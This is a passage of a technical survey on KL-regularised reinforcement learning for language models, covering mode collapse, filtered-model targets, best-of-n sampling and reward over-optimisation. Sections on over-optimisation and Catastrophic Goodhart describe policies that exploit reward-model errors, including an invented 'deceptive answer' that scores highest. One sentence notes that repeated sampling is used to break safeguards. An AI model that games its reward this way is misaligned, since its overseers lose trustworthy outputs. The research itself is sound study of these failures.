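| 0.1 | 0.999999 | 0.062 | 2.30 |
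| 0.9 | 0.999999 | 0.086 | 0.11 |

The same β can therefore have very different effects on different base models. Dymetman suggests that developers choose μ, estimate A by running the checker on a batch of base-model outputs, and calculate β from the two. The target's KL divergence from the base model never exceeds −log A, the divergence of the filtered model. If the base model is already right 90% of the time, a target with one error in a million is only 0.11 nats away.

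Problems also differ in difficulty, so a single β gives a different μ for each one. At β = 0.23, the target solves a problem 99% of the time if the base model solves it half the time, but only 45% of the time if the base model solves it once in a hundred attempts. Tang and Munos used β = 0.001 for mathematics. At that value, exp(1/β) is so large that the target is practically the filtered model on any problem the base model solves at a measurable rate.

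### When the network cannot follow the target

If training always reached its target, a small β would make the model correct without losing any variety among its correct answers. Dymetman argues that networks cannot represent the target exactly and that, among the policies they can represent, a small β favours concentrated ones. For any two policies π and π′ with validity rates μ and μ′,

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β · [ KL(π′‖π0) − KL(π‖π0) ]

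As β approaches zero, so does the second term, and even a slight advantage in correctness determines which policy scores higher. In the five-output example, suppose one policy is right 93% of the time and almost matches the filtered model's proportions, while another is right 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. Their divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22, so the concentrated policy scores higher on J whenever β is below about 0.064.

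Concentrated policies are also easy for an autoregressive model to represent. The model only has to make the right token very probable at each step to produce one correct text, but matching the filtered model requires it to adjust the probabilities wherever correct texts branch, based on the correct texts that can still follow.

Dymetman tests the argument on a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 27 possible sequences. Nine of these satisfy the rule that the first token must equal the last. In the base model, the third token depends on both earlier tokens, and 35% of outputs follow the rule. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so it cannot represent the filtered model, where the third token must equal the first.

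Gradient ascent on J, starting from the base model, gave the results below. Entropy, the average of −log π(x), measures how widely a policy spreads its probability.

| β | Entropy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest widely spread |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

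The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. As β fell, the policy's validity rose to almost 1. Its total variation distance from the filtered model shrank at first, as wrong sequences disappeared, and then grew to 0.67, although Dymetman found a bigram policy at a distance of 0.37. The forward KL from the filtered model rose throughout, to about 6.3. The best bigram policy by that measure reaches 1.02, but it follows the rule only 39% of the time, too rarely for anyone who needs correct outputs. Eight random base models gave the same pattern, with validity averaging 99.6% and forward KL averaging 5.86 at β = 0.02.

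The limits of the bigram model explain only part of this collapse. For a bigram policy to always be correct, its second token must determine the third, and therefore the first. It can then produce at most three sequences, but in any proportions. A policy that writes 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions is as correct as one that always writes 000, and it has a lower KL penalty. At β = 0.1 it scores about 0.83 on J, compared with 0.78 for the policy that always writes 000. The final collapse from three sequences to one therefore happens because the optimiser fails to find the best bigram policy.

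Dymetman reports a similar failure even with a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. Gradient ascent from the base model collapsed at small β, but starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Lowering β gradually during training might therefore help, though Dymetman did not pursue this.

The convergence of the target, the infinite reverse KL and the formulas for μ and J are exact results. Dymetman acknowledges that the claim that a small β will drive large language models towards a few outputs is a qualitative prediction. A later section covers the proof that no standard autoregressive model can represent certain filtered models. How closely a particular network can approximate such a filtered model, and whether its best available policy is concentrated on a few outputs, are empirical questions.

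### Collapse in the target itself

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training can lose variety even when it reaches its target exactly. Dividing the target's probability for one text by its probability for another removes Z and leaves

log( π*(x1)/π*(x2) ) = log( π0(x1)/π0(x2) ) + ( r(x1) − r(x2) )/β

A small β turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one text e^100, or about 10^43, times as probable as another that was equally likely under the base model. When two texts have equal rewards, the second term is zero, so they keep their base-model ratio at every β. If the base model produces one correct answer fifteen times as often as another, the target does too, however weak the penalty is.

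Between these cases, β determines whether the target favours text with a higher reward or text that is more probable under the base model. In one of the paper's simulations, one peak has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the base model, and a second has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula makes them equally probable at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy did switch from the first peak to the second when β went from 0.15 to 0.10.

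Replacing the usual penalty with the forward KL, KL(π0‖π), does not remove the problem. The target is then β·π0(x)/(λ − r(x)), as Tang and Munos derived, and equally rewarded texts again keep their base-model ratio. The paper also proves that the gradient of this objective is generally not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Training with a forward KL penalty towards the base model therefore differs from minimising the forward KL to a chosen target, as GDC does, and does not guarantee that the model covers every good answer.

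The remedy changes the reward. Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) picks an anchor z, the good answer in the batch that is most probable under the base model. Every answer x whose reward is above a threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + β · [ log π0(z) − log π0(x) ]

Other answers keep their original rewards. Substituting the new reward into the target gives every good answer the same weight, π0(z)·exp(r(z)/β), because the π0(x) terms cancel. The change in reward is small: if the anchor is four times as probable as another correct answer and β is 0.01, the rarer answer's reward rises by 0.01·ln 4 ≈ 0.014.

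In a test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to generate a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. With the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model generated more often. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers almost equally often.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests, with a learned reward model. A separate reward model scored the results at 1.45 for MARA with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. The standard errors were about 0.1, so only the forward version is clearly ahead. The forward version also gave more functionally distinct answers per request, 4.6 against 4.0. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve over GRPO, and both stayed below the base model. In drug discovery, MARA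 raised the average number of different high-scoring molecules in all four comparisons, for example from 6,569 to 6,834, but some of the gains were within the variation between runs.

Giving every correct text equal weight is not always desirable. Long, rambling solutions far outnumber concise ones, so a policy that matched this target exactly would mostly produce rambling solutions. In practice, MARA adjusts only the texts that the policy generates during training, which limits this effect.

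### How the two explanations compare

Dymetman starts from the same target as GX-Chen and colleagues, and they agree that it preserves the base model's ratios between equally rewarded answers. Dymetman treats the filtered model as the ideal, and so wants to keep a 15-to-1 ratio inherited from the base model. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a distribution diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so they count the same ratio as collapse. Dymetman therefore looks for a better way to approach the target, while GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, replaces it.

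The pass@k evidence favours the explanation that training fails to reach its target. On any problem that the base model can ever solve, the filtered model is right at the first attempt, so its pass@k is 1 for every k. A trained model with a lower pass@256 than the base model therefore cannot be matching a target close to the filtered model. The 1-or-2 experiment supports the same explanation. The ordinary target keeps the base model's ratio between the two answers, so unless the base model almost never wrote 2, runs that produced only 1 gave that answer more probability than the target does.

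Learned reward models, by contrast, nearly always give good answers slightly different scores, and a small β turns these differences into very large probability ratios. Optimising the objective correctly can then reduce the variety of answers.

### A feedback loop during training

Policies can overshoot a target even when all correct answers earn the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model that chooses among a list of outcomes by applying a softmax to one adjustable score for each. Under gradient ascent on the average reward, the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

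d/dt log( pi/pj ) = pi · ai − pj · aj

where ai is the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward. Two correct answers have the same a, so the one that is already more probable grows faster.

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong one has 0.4. By the time training has reduced the wrong answer's probability to 1%, the ratio of the correct answers' probabilities has grown from 2 to about 8, whereas the filtered model would keep it at 2. The effect weakens as accuracy improves, because aᵢ shrinks towards zero for the correct answers.

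The feedback loop comes from the way gradient ascent changes the probabilities, as well as from the reward. Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as a consequence of the objective that no optimisation algorithm can avoid, but their equation depends on the softmax and on ordinary gradient ascent. In the idealised training considered earlier, each text's probability grows at a relative rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. The factors pi and pj are then absent, so equally rewarded answers keep their ratio.

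Their correction divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome within the group of samples. Each outcome's probability then converges to a value proportional to its reward. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one, while the corrected version found all four and reduced the distance to the desired distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The correction requires a way to recognise when two outputs are the same outcome. This is easy for final numerical answers but hard for long proofs, which almost never repeat word for word.

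### Training towards the filtered model with α-divergences

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, keep the filtered model as the target and change the divergence. They use the α-divergences, a family with one adjustable number, α, that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. Their method, α-DPG, extends the distributional policy gradient from the previous section. If p is the filtered model, each text x that the policy writes earns

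[ ( p(x)/π(x) )^(1 − α) − 1 ] / (1 − α)

At α = 0, a correct text that is a thousand times less likely under the policy than under the target receives a reward of 999, and a wrong text receives a penalty of 1. At α = 0.999, the reward is about 7 and the penalty 1,000, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the text is correct. The penalty for a wrong text is finite for any α below 1, so the filtered model can be used as a target. Calculating p(x) requires the base model's success rate on each problem, which the researchers estimated from just four responses. Using 128 gave no clear benefit.

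They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They used about 10,000 solvable problems, held back 200 of them for testing, and generated 256 proofs for each test problem.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
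| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Training on pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty started well ahead of the base model, but the base model overtook it at about k = 16. On one problem, GRPO produced sixteen identical proofs. Training with α = 0.999 gave much the same result as GRPO, while smaller values of α lowered first-attempt accuracy but widened coverage. The variety of lemmas used in the proofs followed the same order, with an entropy of 4.14 for the base model, 3.87 for α = 0.25 and 2.60 for GRPO.

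With 200 test problems, half a percentage point is one problem. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained using α-DPG with α = 0.25 solved four more problems than the base model, and the model trained using GRPO solved eleven fewer. The drop under GRPO is more convincing than the small gain under α-DPG.

Kruszewski and colleagues blame the divergence for the loss of diversity and consider the target sound. The run with β = 0.1 complicates this conclusion, because it kept its coverage despite using an ordinary reverse KL penalty. But it also stopped far from its target. That target, by the formula for μ, is right more than 99.9% of the time on any problem that the base model solves in at least 5% of attempts, while the trained model averaged only 60.7% on the test set. The penalty may have preserved coverage only by slowing the policy's movement away from the base model. None of the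 α-DPG models came close to the filtered model's accuracy either. Part of the gap may come from imperfect generalisation, since the test problems were not in the training data.

The researchers report that training is unstable when α is about 0.5 or lower unless they cap the rewards, which they did at 10. They also note that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model. They could not tell whether the choice of α matters because it changes the best policy the network can represent or because it changes the path of training. They suggest raising α gradually during training to find out.

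*Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a distribution-matching loss to GRPO and reports gains on combinatorial puzzles, where many answers are valid but few are close to optimal. On puzzles posed as text, its method scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On versions with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. The rewards measure how good an answer is rather than only whether it is right, so variety helps by leading the model to better solutions.

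### Collapse after long training

Diversity can keep falling after a model has stopped making mistakes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a small transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. With a reward of 1 for a valid path and no KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs and then kept losing variety. They show that such training is equivalent to imitating the model's own correct outputs. A valid path can therefore become rarer by chance from one round to the next, and if it stops appearing, it is no longer reinforced. A KL penalty preserved more variety but reduced accuracy. GRPO should be less prone to this drift, because it subtracts the group's average reward and so makes no update when every answer in a group is correct.

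*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* reports a more damaging outcome, in which accuracy itself drops suddenly after a long improvement. This happened in Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO, DAPO and the related algorithm GSPO, and also with GRPO plus a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. The paper attributes the drop to the loss of distinct problem-solving strategies. Its theorem from the previous section, that a large enough reward advantage leaves nearly all the probability on the best strategy, also holds with a Jensen–Shannon penalty.

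The theorem treats each strategy as a single choice with a fixed reward, but the target for whole texts behaves differently. Suppose the base model uses two methods equally often, and they succeed 90% and 80% of the time. The filtered model removes the failed attempts from both, so it uses the methods in a ratio of 9 to 8. If a policy could only choose between the methods, without improving how it carries out either, its expected rewards would be their success rates. With the usual KL penalty at β = 0.01, it would optimally use the better method e^10, or about 22,000, times as often as the other. A limited network can therefore lose a useful method even though the checker gives every correct answer the same reward.

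The paper's remedy, Mesh Learning, uses another model to write hints that suggest different methods for each training problem. It also adds a penalty that stops any one method from dominating the updates. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, this raised scores by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models.

### Whether training can extend what a model solves

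Yue and colleagues' result led many researchers to conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. The proof experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues is consistent with this view. On the one problem they examined, every trained model's solutions were already probable under the base model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the theoretical argument that these algorithms have nothing to reinforce if the base model never generates a correct answer.

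A softmax model gives every correct answer some probability, so the obstacle is drawing enough samples to find one. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a group of eight samples will almost never contain a success. But training on other problems changes the same weights, which can raise the success rate on this problem until successes begin to appear.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports an experiment that grouped problems by how often the model had solved them and trained on each group separately. Training only on problems with no observed success raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered it, and the loss grew with the success rate. A fall in overall pass@k can therefore hide gains on hard problems, because most updates in ordinary training come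 from problems the model can already solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* similarly argues that easy problems benefit from concentrating probability, while problems at the edge of the model's ability need variety.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, provided something outside the reward makes the hardest problems learnable. It proposes arranging the training in a curriculum, because a problem with no correct samples provides no successful reasoning to learn from. The survey reports a similar emerging consensus that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model already does well, but can produce new behaviour on problems just beyond the base model's ability.

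## Best-of-n sampling compared with reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model without retraining the language model. It draws n answers from the base model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, in several experiments, it matched or beat KL-regularised reinforcement learning at the same divergence from the base model.

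### The distribution of the winning answer

Suppose that no two texts have the same reward. Let F(x) be the probability that a base-model text scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than x only if all n draws do, which has probability F(x)^n. The probability that x itself wins is therefore

πn(x) = F(x)^n − F⁻(x)^n

With n = 4 and the four replies from the section on RLHF, best-of-n sampling returns reply A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.5^4 ≈ 0.063. It returns reply B if every draw is A or B and at least one is B, which has probability 0.8^4 − 0.5^4 ≈ 0.347.

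| | Base model | Best of 4 | Posterior, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| B (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0.347 | 0.238 |
| C (reward 2) | 0.15 | 0.405 | 0.323 |
| D (reward 3) | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.293 |
| Average reward | 0.75 | 1.71 | 1.76 |
| KL from base model | 0 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Best-of-4 achieves slightly less reward than the posterior and diverges slightly more from the base model. A posterior with a slightly smaller β would achieve a reward of about 1.80 at a divergence of 0.57.

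### The KL formula and its limits

Real answers are usually long, and each has a tiny probability. Let u be the share of base-model texts that score below x. Over draws from the base model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below a given u with probability u^n, so the winner's u has density n·u^(n−1). Best-of-n multiplies each text's probability by this factor:

πn(x) = π0(x) · n · u^(n−1)

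The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of the factor over winning texts, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. For winners, log u averages −1/n, so

KL(πn‖π0) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound when the model has finitely many outputs. It becomes exact only as every output's probability shrinks to zero. The formula counts every draw as a new text, but a repeated text adds no new option to choose from. For the four replies at n = 100, the formula gives 3.62, while the true divergence is 2.95. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence can never exceed ln 20 ≈ 3.00, the divergence of a policy that always gives reply D.

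If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore accurate for open-ended answers and moderate n, but not for questions with one obvious answer. Beirami and colleagues found that for "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above the true value when n was about 20. Published comparisons that relied on it may have made best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

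Best-of-n sampling also has a limited win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. Each of the n + 1 independent draws (the n candidates and the fresh answer) is equally likely to be the best, so the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). This limit is 80% for n = 4, and ties reduce the win rate to 78% for the four replies.

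### Why best-of-n comes close to the posterior

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers. If reply D had a reward of 3,000 instead of 3, best-of-4 would choose it just as often, while the posterior would choose it almost every time. But best-of-n is an exact posterior for a different reward, log u, as Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND*. The factor n·u^(n−1) equals n·exp((n − 1)·log u), which is the weighting in the target of KL-regularised training with that reward and β = 1/(n − 1). The reward needs a correction when outputs can repeat.

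The reward log u penalises bad answers more than it rewards excellent ones. It rises by 3.9 from the bottom 1% to the median, but by only 0.7 from the median to the top.

If the original rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, best-of-n sampling loses little by using their ranks. No policy can then gain more than σ·√(2·KL) over the base model's average reward. The best of four draws gains 1.03σ on average, compared with a maximum of 1.13σ at the same KL divergence. For n = 1,000, the figures are 3.24σ and 3.44σ. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives, under strong assumptions, the KL penalty weight that matches best-of-n sampling. For large n, this weight is roughly σ/√(2·log n).

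Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that best-of-n and the posterior achieve the same average reward per token in the limit of long texts when n is set to the exponential of the KL budget. They assume that the model draws every token independently from one distribution and that the reward is a sum of per-token rewards.

The last step of the proof shows that a policy with nearly the same reward as the posterior is also close to it in distribution. If a policy stays within the posterior's KL budget and earns at most ε less reward than the posterior, its J is within ε of the maximum. By the identity for J, its KL divergence to the posterior is then at most ε/β. For the four replies at β = 1, J is 1.15 for best-of-4 and 1.23 for the posterior, so best-of-4's KL divergence to the posterior is 0.08.

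The theorem concerns divergence per token, so the total divergence over a text need not vanish. Real language models also choose each token based on the earlier ones. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies Markov chains, a simple model of such dependence. In numerical tests with random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, Yang and colleagues found that the total divergence stayed below 0.01 for n up to 1,000.

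Soft best-of-n is a variant that picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(r(x)/β), instead of always taking the best. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) treats this as importance sampling from the posterior, which is also the target of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. For a fixed β, the distribution of its answers converges to that posterior as n grows, whereas ordinary best-of-n converges to the single highest-scoring answer.

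### The exponential cost of moving further

For large n, the divergence is about log n − 1, so a divergence of K nats requires about e^(K+1) draws. Ten nats require about 60,000 draws, and 20 nats require about 1.3 billion. Best-of-n can only select answers the unchanged base model produces, and it can't make any answer more than n times as probable as it was under that model.

Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, because each update starts from the already improved policy. In the comparison with GDC, the policy trained on reward alone reached a KL divergence of 78 nats from GPT-2. Best-of-n would need about 2 × 10^34 samples per output to reach the same divergence.

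One way to save draws is to stop at the first answer whose score passes a threshold. If a quarter of the base model's answers pass, this method takes four draws on average and wins 87.5% of comparisons with the base model, at a KL divergence of 1.39 from it. Best-of-10 wins up to 91% at almost the same divergence but always takes ten draws. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n wins more often for a given divergence, while the threshold method wins more often for a given amount of computation.

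Attackers can also use repeated sampling. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, someone who draws 1,000 answers and keeps the most harmful has a 63% chance of finding one. Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-n to break models' safeguards in this way.

### Over-optimisation measured with a gold reward model

Over-optimisation occurs when further gains in the reward-model score make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning in a controlled setting. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.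 They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL(π‖π0), these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

Here a measures the initial benefit and b the later harm, and each method has its own values of a and b. The best-of-n curve returns to the base model's quality at four times the divergence at which it peaks, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats.

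Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the two policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much each method optimises, since a policy can change in many ways that do not affect the reward. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold-score curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

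In the experiments described in the RLHF section, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it worked like early stopping. This result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the drift from the base model, even in runs without a penalty.

Gao and colleagues attribute the falling gold score mainly to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy alone cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, so more optimisation still helps.

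The experiment used 2022 models, and its gold model cannot reveal cases where human labellers are mistaken. Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found the pattern in direct preference methods, which have no separate reward model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports it for best-of-n with three base models on GSM8K. Because the proxy score alone cannot show where to stop increasing n, the paper gives a method for estimating the true reward at each n from samples.

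### Rare, very large reward errors

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves on average, but a small movement can be enough to exploit a bad reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. They prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than every exponential exp(−t·x). If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the base model.

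Suppose the reward of a base-model text exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that one text in a billion has a reward above 1,000. A policy that produces such texts once in a thousand raises the average reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.013 nats. With a threshold of a million and a frequency of one in a million, the gain is still 1.5 but the divergence falls to 0.00003 nats. In both cases, nearly all of the policy's outputs are ordinary base-model text. If the probability of exceeding t fell as exp(−t) instead, producing texts above t with frequency 1/t would raise the average reward by about 1 and give a divergence of about 1 nat, however high the threshold.

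For heavy-tailed rewards, Z, the average of exp(r(x)/β) over base-model texts, is infinite for every β, so the posterior does not exist. A real model with a maximum text length has a finite Z, but a few extreme errors could still dominate it.

Best-of-n would need at least a million draws to raise a probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Even with this limit, selecting by score can still fail. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors in the score are independent of utility and have much heavier tails than utility, texts above a very high score threshold are on average no more useful than ordinary texts.

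Researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, which have light tails, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it does not rule out rarer and larger errors.

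If errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw utility fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and utility are not independent in practice. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers accurately but make large errors, in both directions, on mediocre ones. The highest-scoring answers would then mostly be mediocre ones that the reward model had overrated, even though its errors average zero at every level of quality.

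Capping the reward prevents the extreme case, but it can distort tasks in which large gains or losses actually occur. A trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Coverage and the decline at large n

The true reward from best-of-n sampling can fall as n grows, even when rewards have an upper limit. In an invented example, the base model gives a good answer 20% of the time, with a proxy score and a true reward of 0.9. It gives a deceptive answer 0.1% of the time, with a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 0. All other answers have a proxy score and a true reward of 0.

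| n | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off in general. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on base-model answers, and let R be the highest possible reward. They compare best-of-n with a good policy π*, whose coverage C is the average of π*(x)/π0(x) over its own answers. C is large when the base model rarely gives the answers that π* gives. Up to a constant factor, and once n is large enough, best-of-n falls short of the true reward of π* by at most

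R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(n · ε²)

The first term shrinks with n because more draws make a good answer more likely. The second grows with n because best-of-n can make each error up to n times as frequent. With the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), which is 0.01 when ε is 0.001, whereas the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. Best-of-n can match that method's rate, a shortfall proportional to ε, when no answer is much more probable under π* than under the base model.

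Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the target

π0(x) · max(0, r(x) − λ)/β

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the optimum under a chi-squared penalty, which χPO also uses in training. The algorithm estimates λ from a batch of answers and then accepts each answer with a probability proportional to max(0, r(x) − λ). In the example above with β = 0.1, λ is about 0.40, the deceptive answer has a probability of 0.6%, and the average true reward is 0.89. More draws bring the algorithm closer to this target without making the target itself more extreme. The operator still has to choose β well, since a value below 0.0001 would select only the deceptive answer.

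Sampling with a linear weight also takes fewer draws than sampling with an exponential one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the method needs on the order of ten draws, while rejection sampling from the KL posterior can need about 22,000.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, using Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the base model, with margins of about one point.

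| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The remedy was clearly better only with the weakest reward model. The comparison also favoured it, because the researchers chose its best β but fixed n at 8,192. On two other benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, the error margins were too wide to show which method was better.

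Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue against judging these methods by expected true reward, because reward models learn from pairwise comparisons. They prove that earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal when judged by win rate. Best-of-n can still exploit errors in the reward model under this measure, so they propose a variant that provably avoids this and keeps the optimal statistical performance. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models with calibrated weights and adjusts the base model's temperature. It reports less exploitation of reward errors on mathematics problems and questions about images.

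### Training best-of-n into the weights

Best-of-n generates n outputs for every one it returns. Several methods avoid this by training a policy to imitate the distribution of the winning outputs, so that a single sample is enough. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) found that the obvious method, ordinary fine-tuning on winning answers, gave a poor balance of reward and divergence.

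Their own method minimises the reverse KL to πn. A lower bound on its objective is

(n − 1) · E[log F⁻(x)] − KL(π‖π0)

This is RLHF with a rank in place of the reward, and PPO can optimise it. Before training, the researchers estimate the ranks by scoring a set of base-model answers for each prompt. About 250 answers per prompt were enough in their tests, and even 32 gave competitive results. Increasing n does not require more samples, because n is only a number in the objective.

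They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts using the variational version of best-of-100, which generates one summary per output instead of 100. A larger reward model scored true best-of-100 highest at every sampling temperature. The variational version beat PPO with the ordinary reward at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1. In one example, the starting model's summary scored 3.1, PPO's 4.6, the variational version's 6.8 and best-of-100's 9.2, so variational training recovered only part of best-of-100's gain.

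BoNBoN, which Gui and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains on the best and worst of n answers with a loss like that of IPO. The formula for πn fixes the average gap between the two answers' log ratios at (n − 1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), or 5.5 for n = 4. A second term in the loss raises the probability of the best answer. In the summarisation test by Amini and colleagues, BoNBoN was competitive at the two lower temperatures, but at higher temperatures its average reward fell close to that of the starting model or below it.

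BOND minimises a weighted sum of forward and reverse KL to the best-of-n distribution. The forward term trains the model to imitate winning answers, and the reverse term gives a policy gradient with the rank as reward. Sessa and colleagues compared an equal mixture with each divergence alone on news summaries, using a T5 model and n = 8. The mixture reduced both divergences and raised the reward ranks about as much as reverse KL alone, while forward KL alone raised them less.

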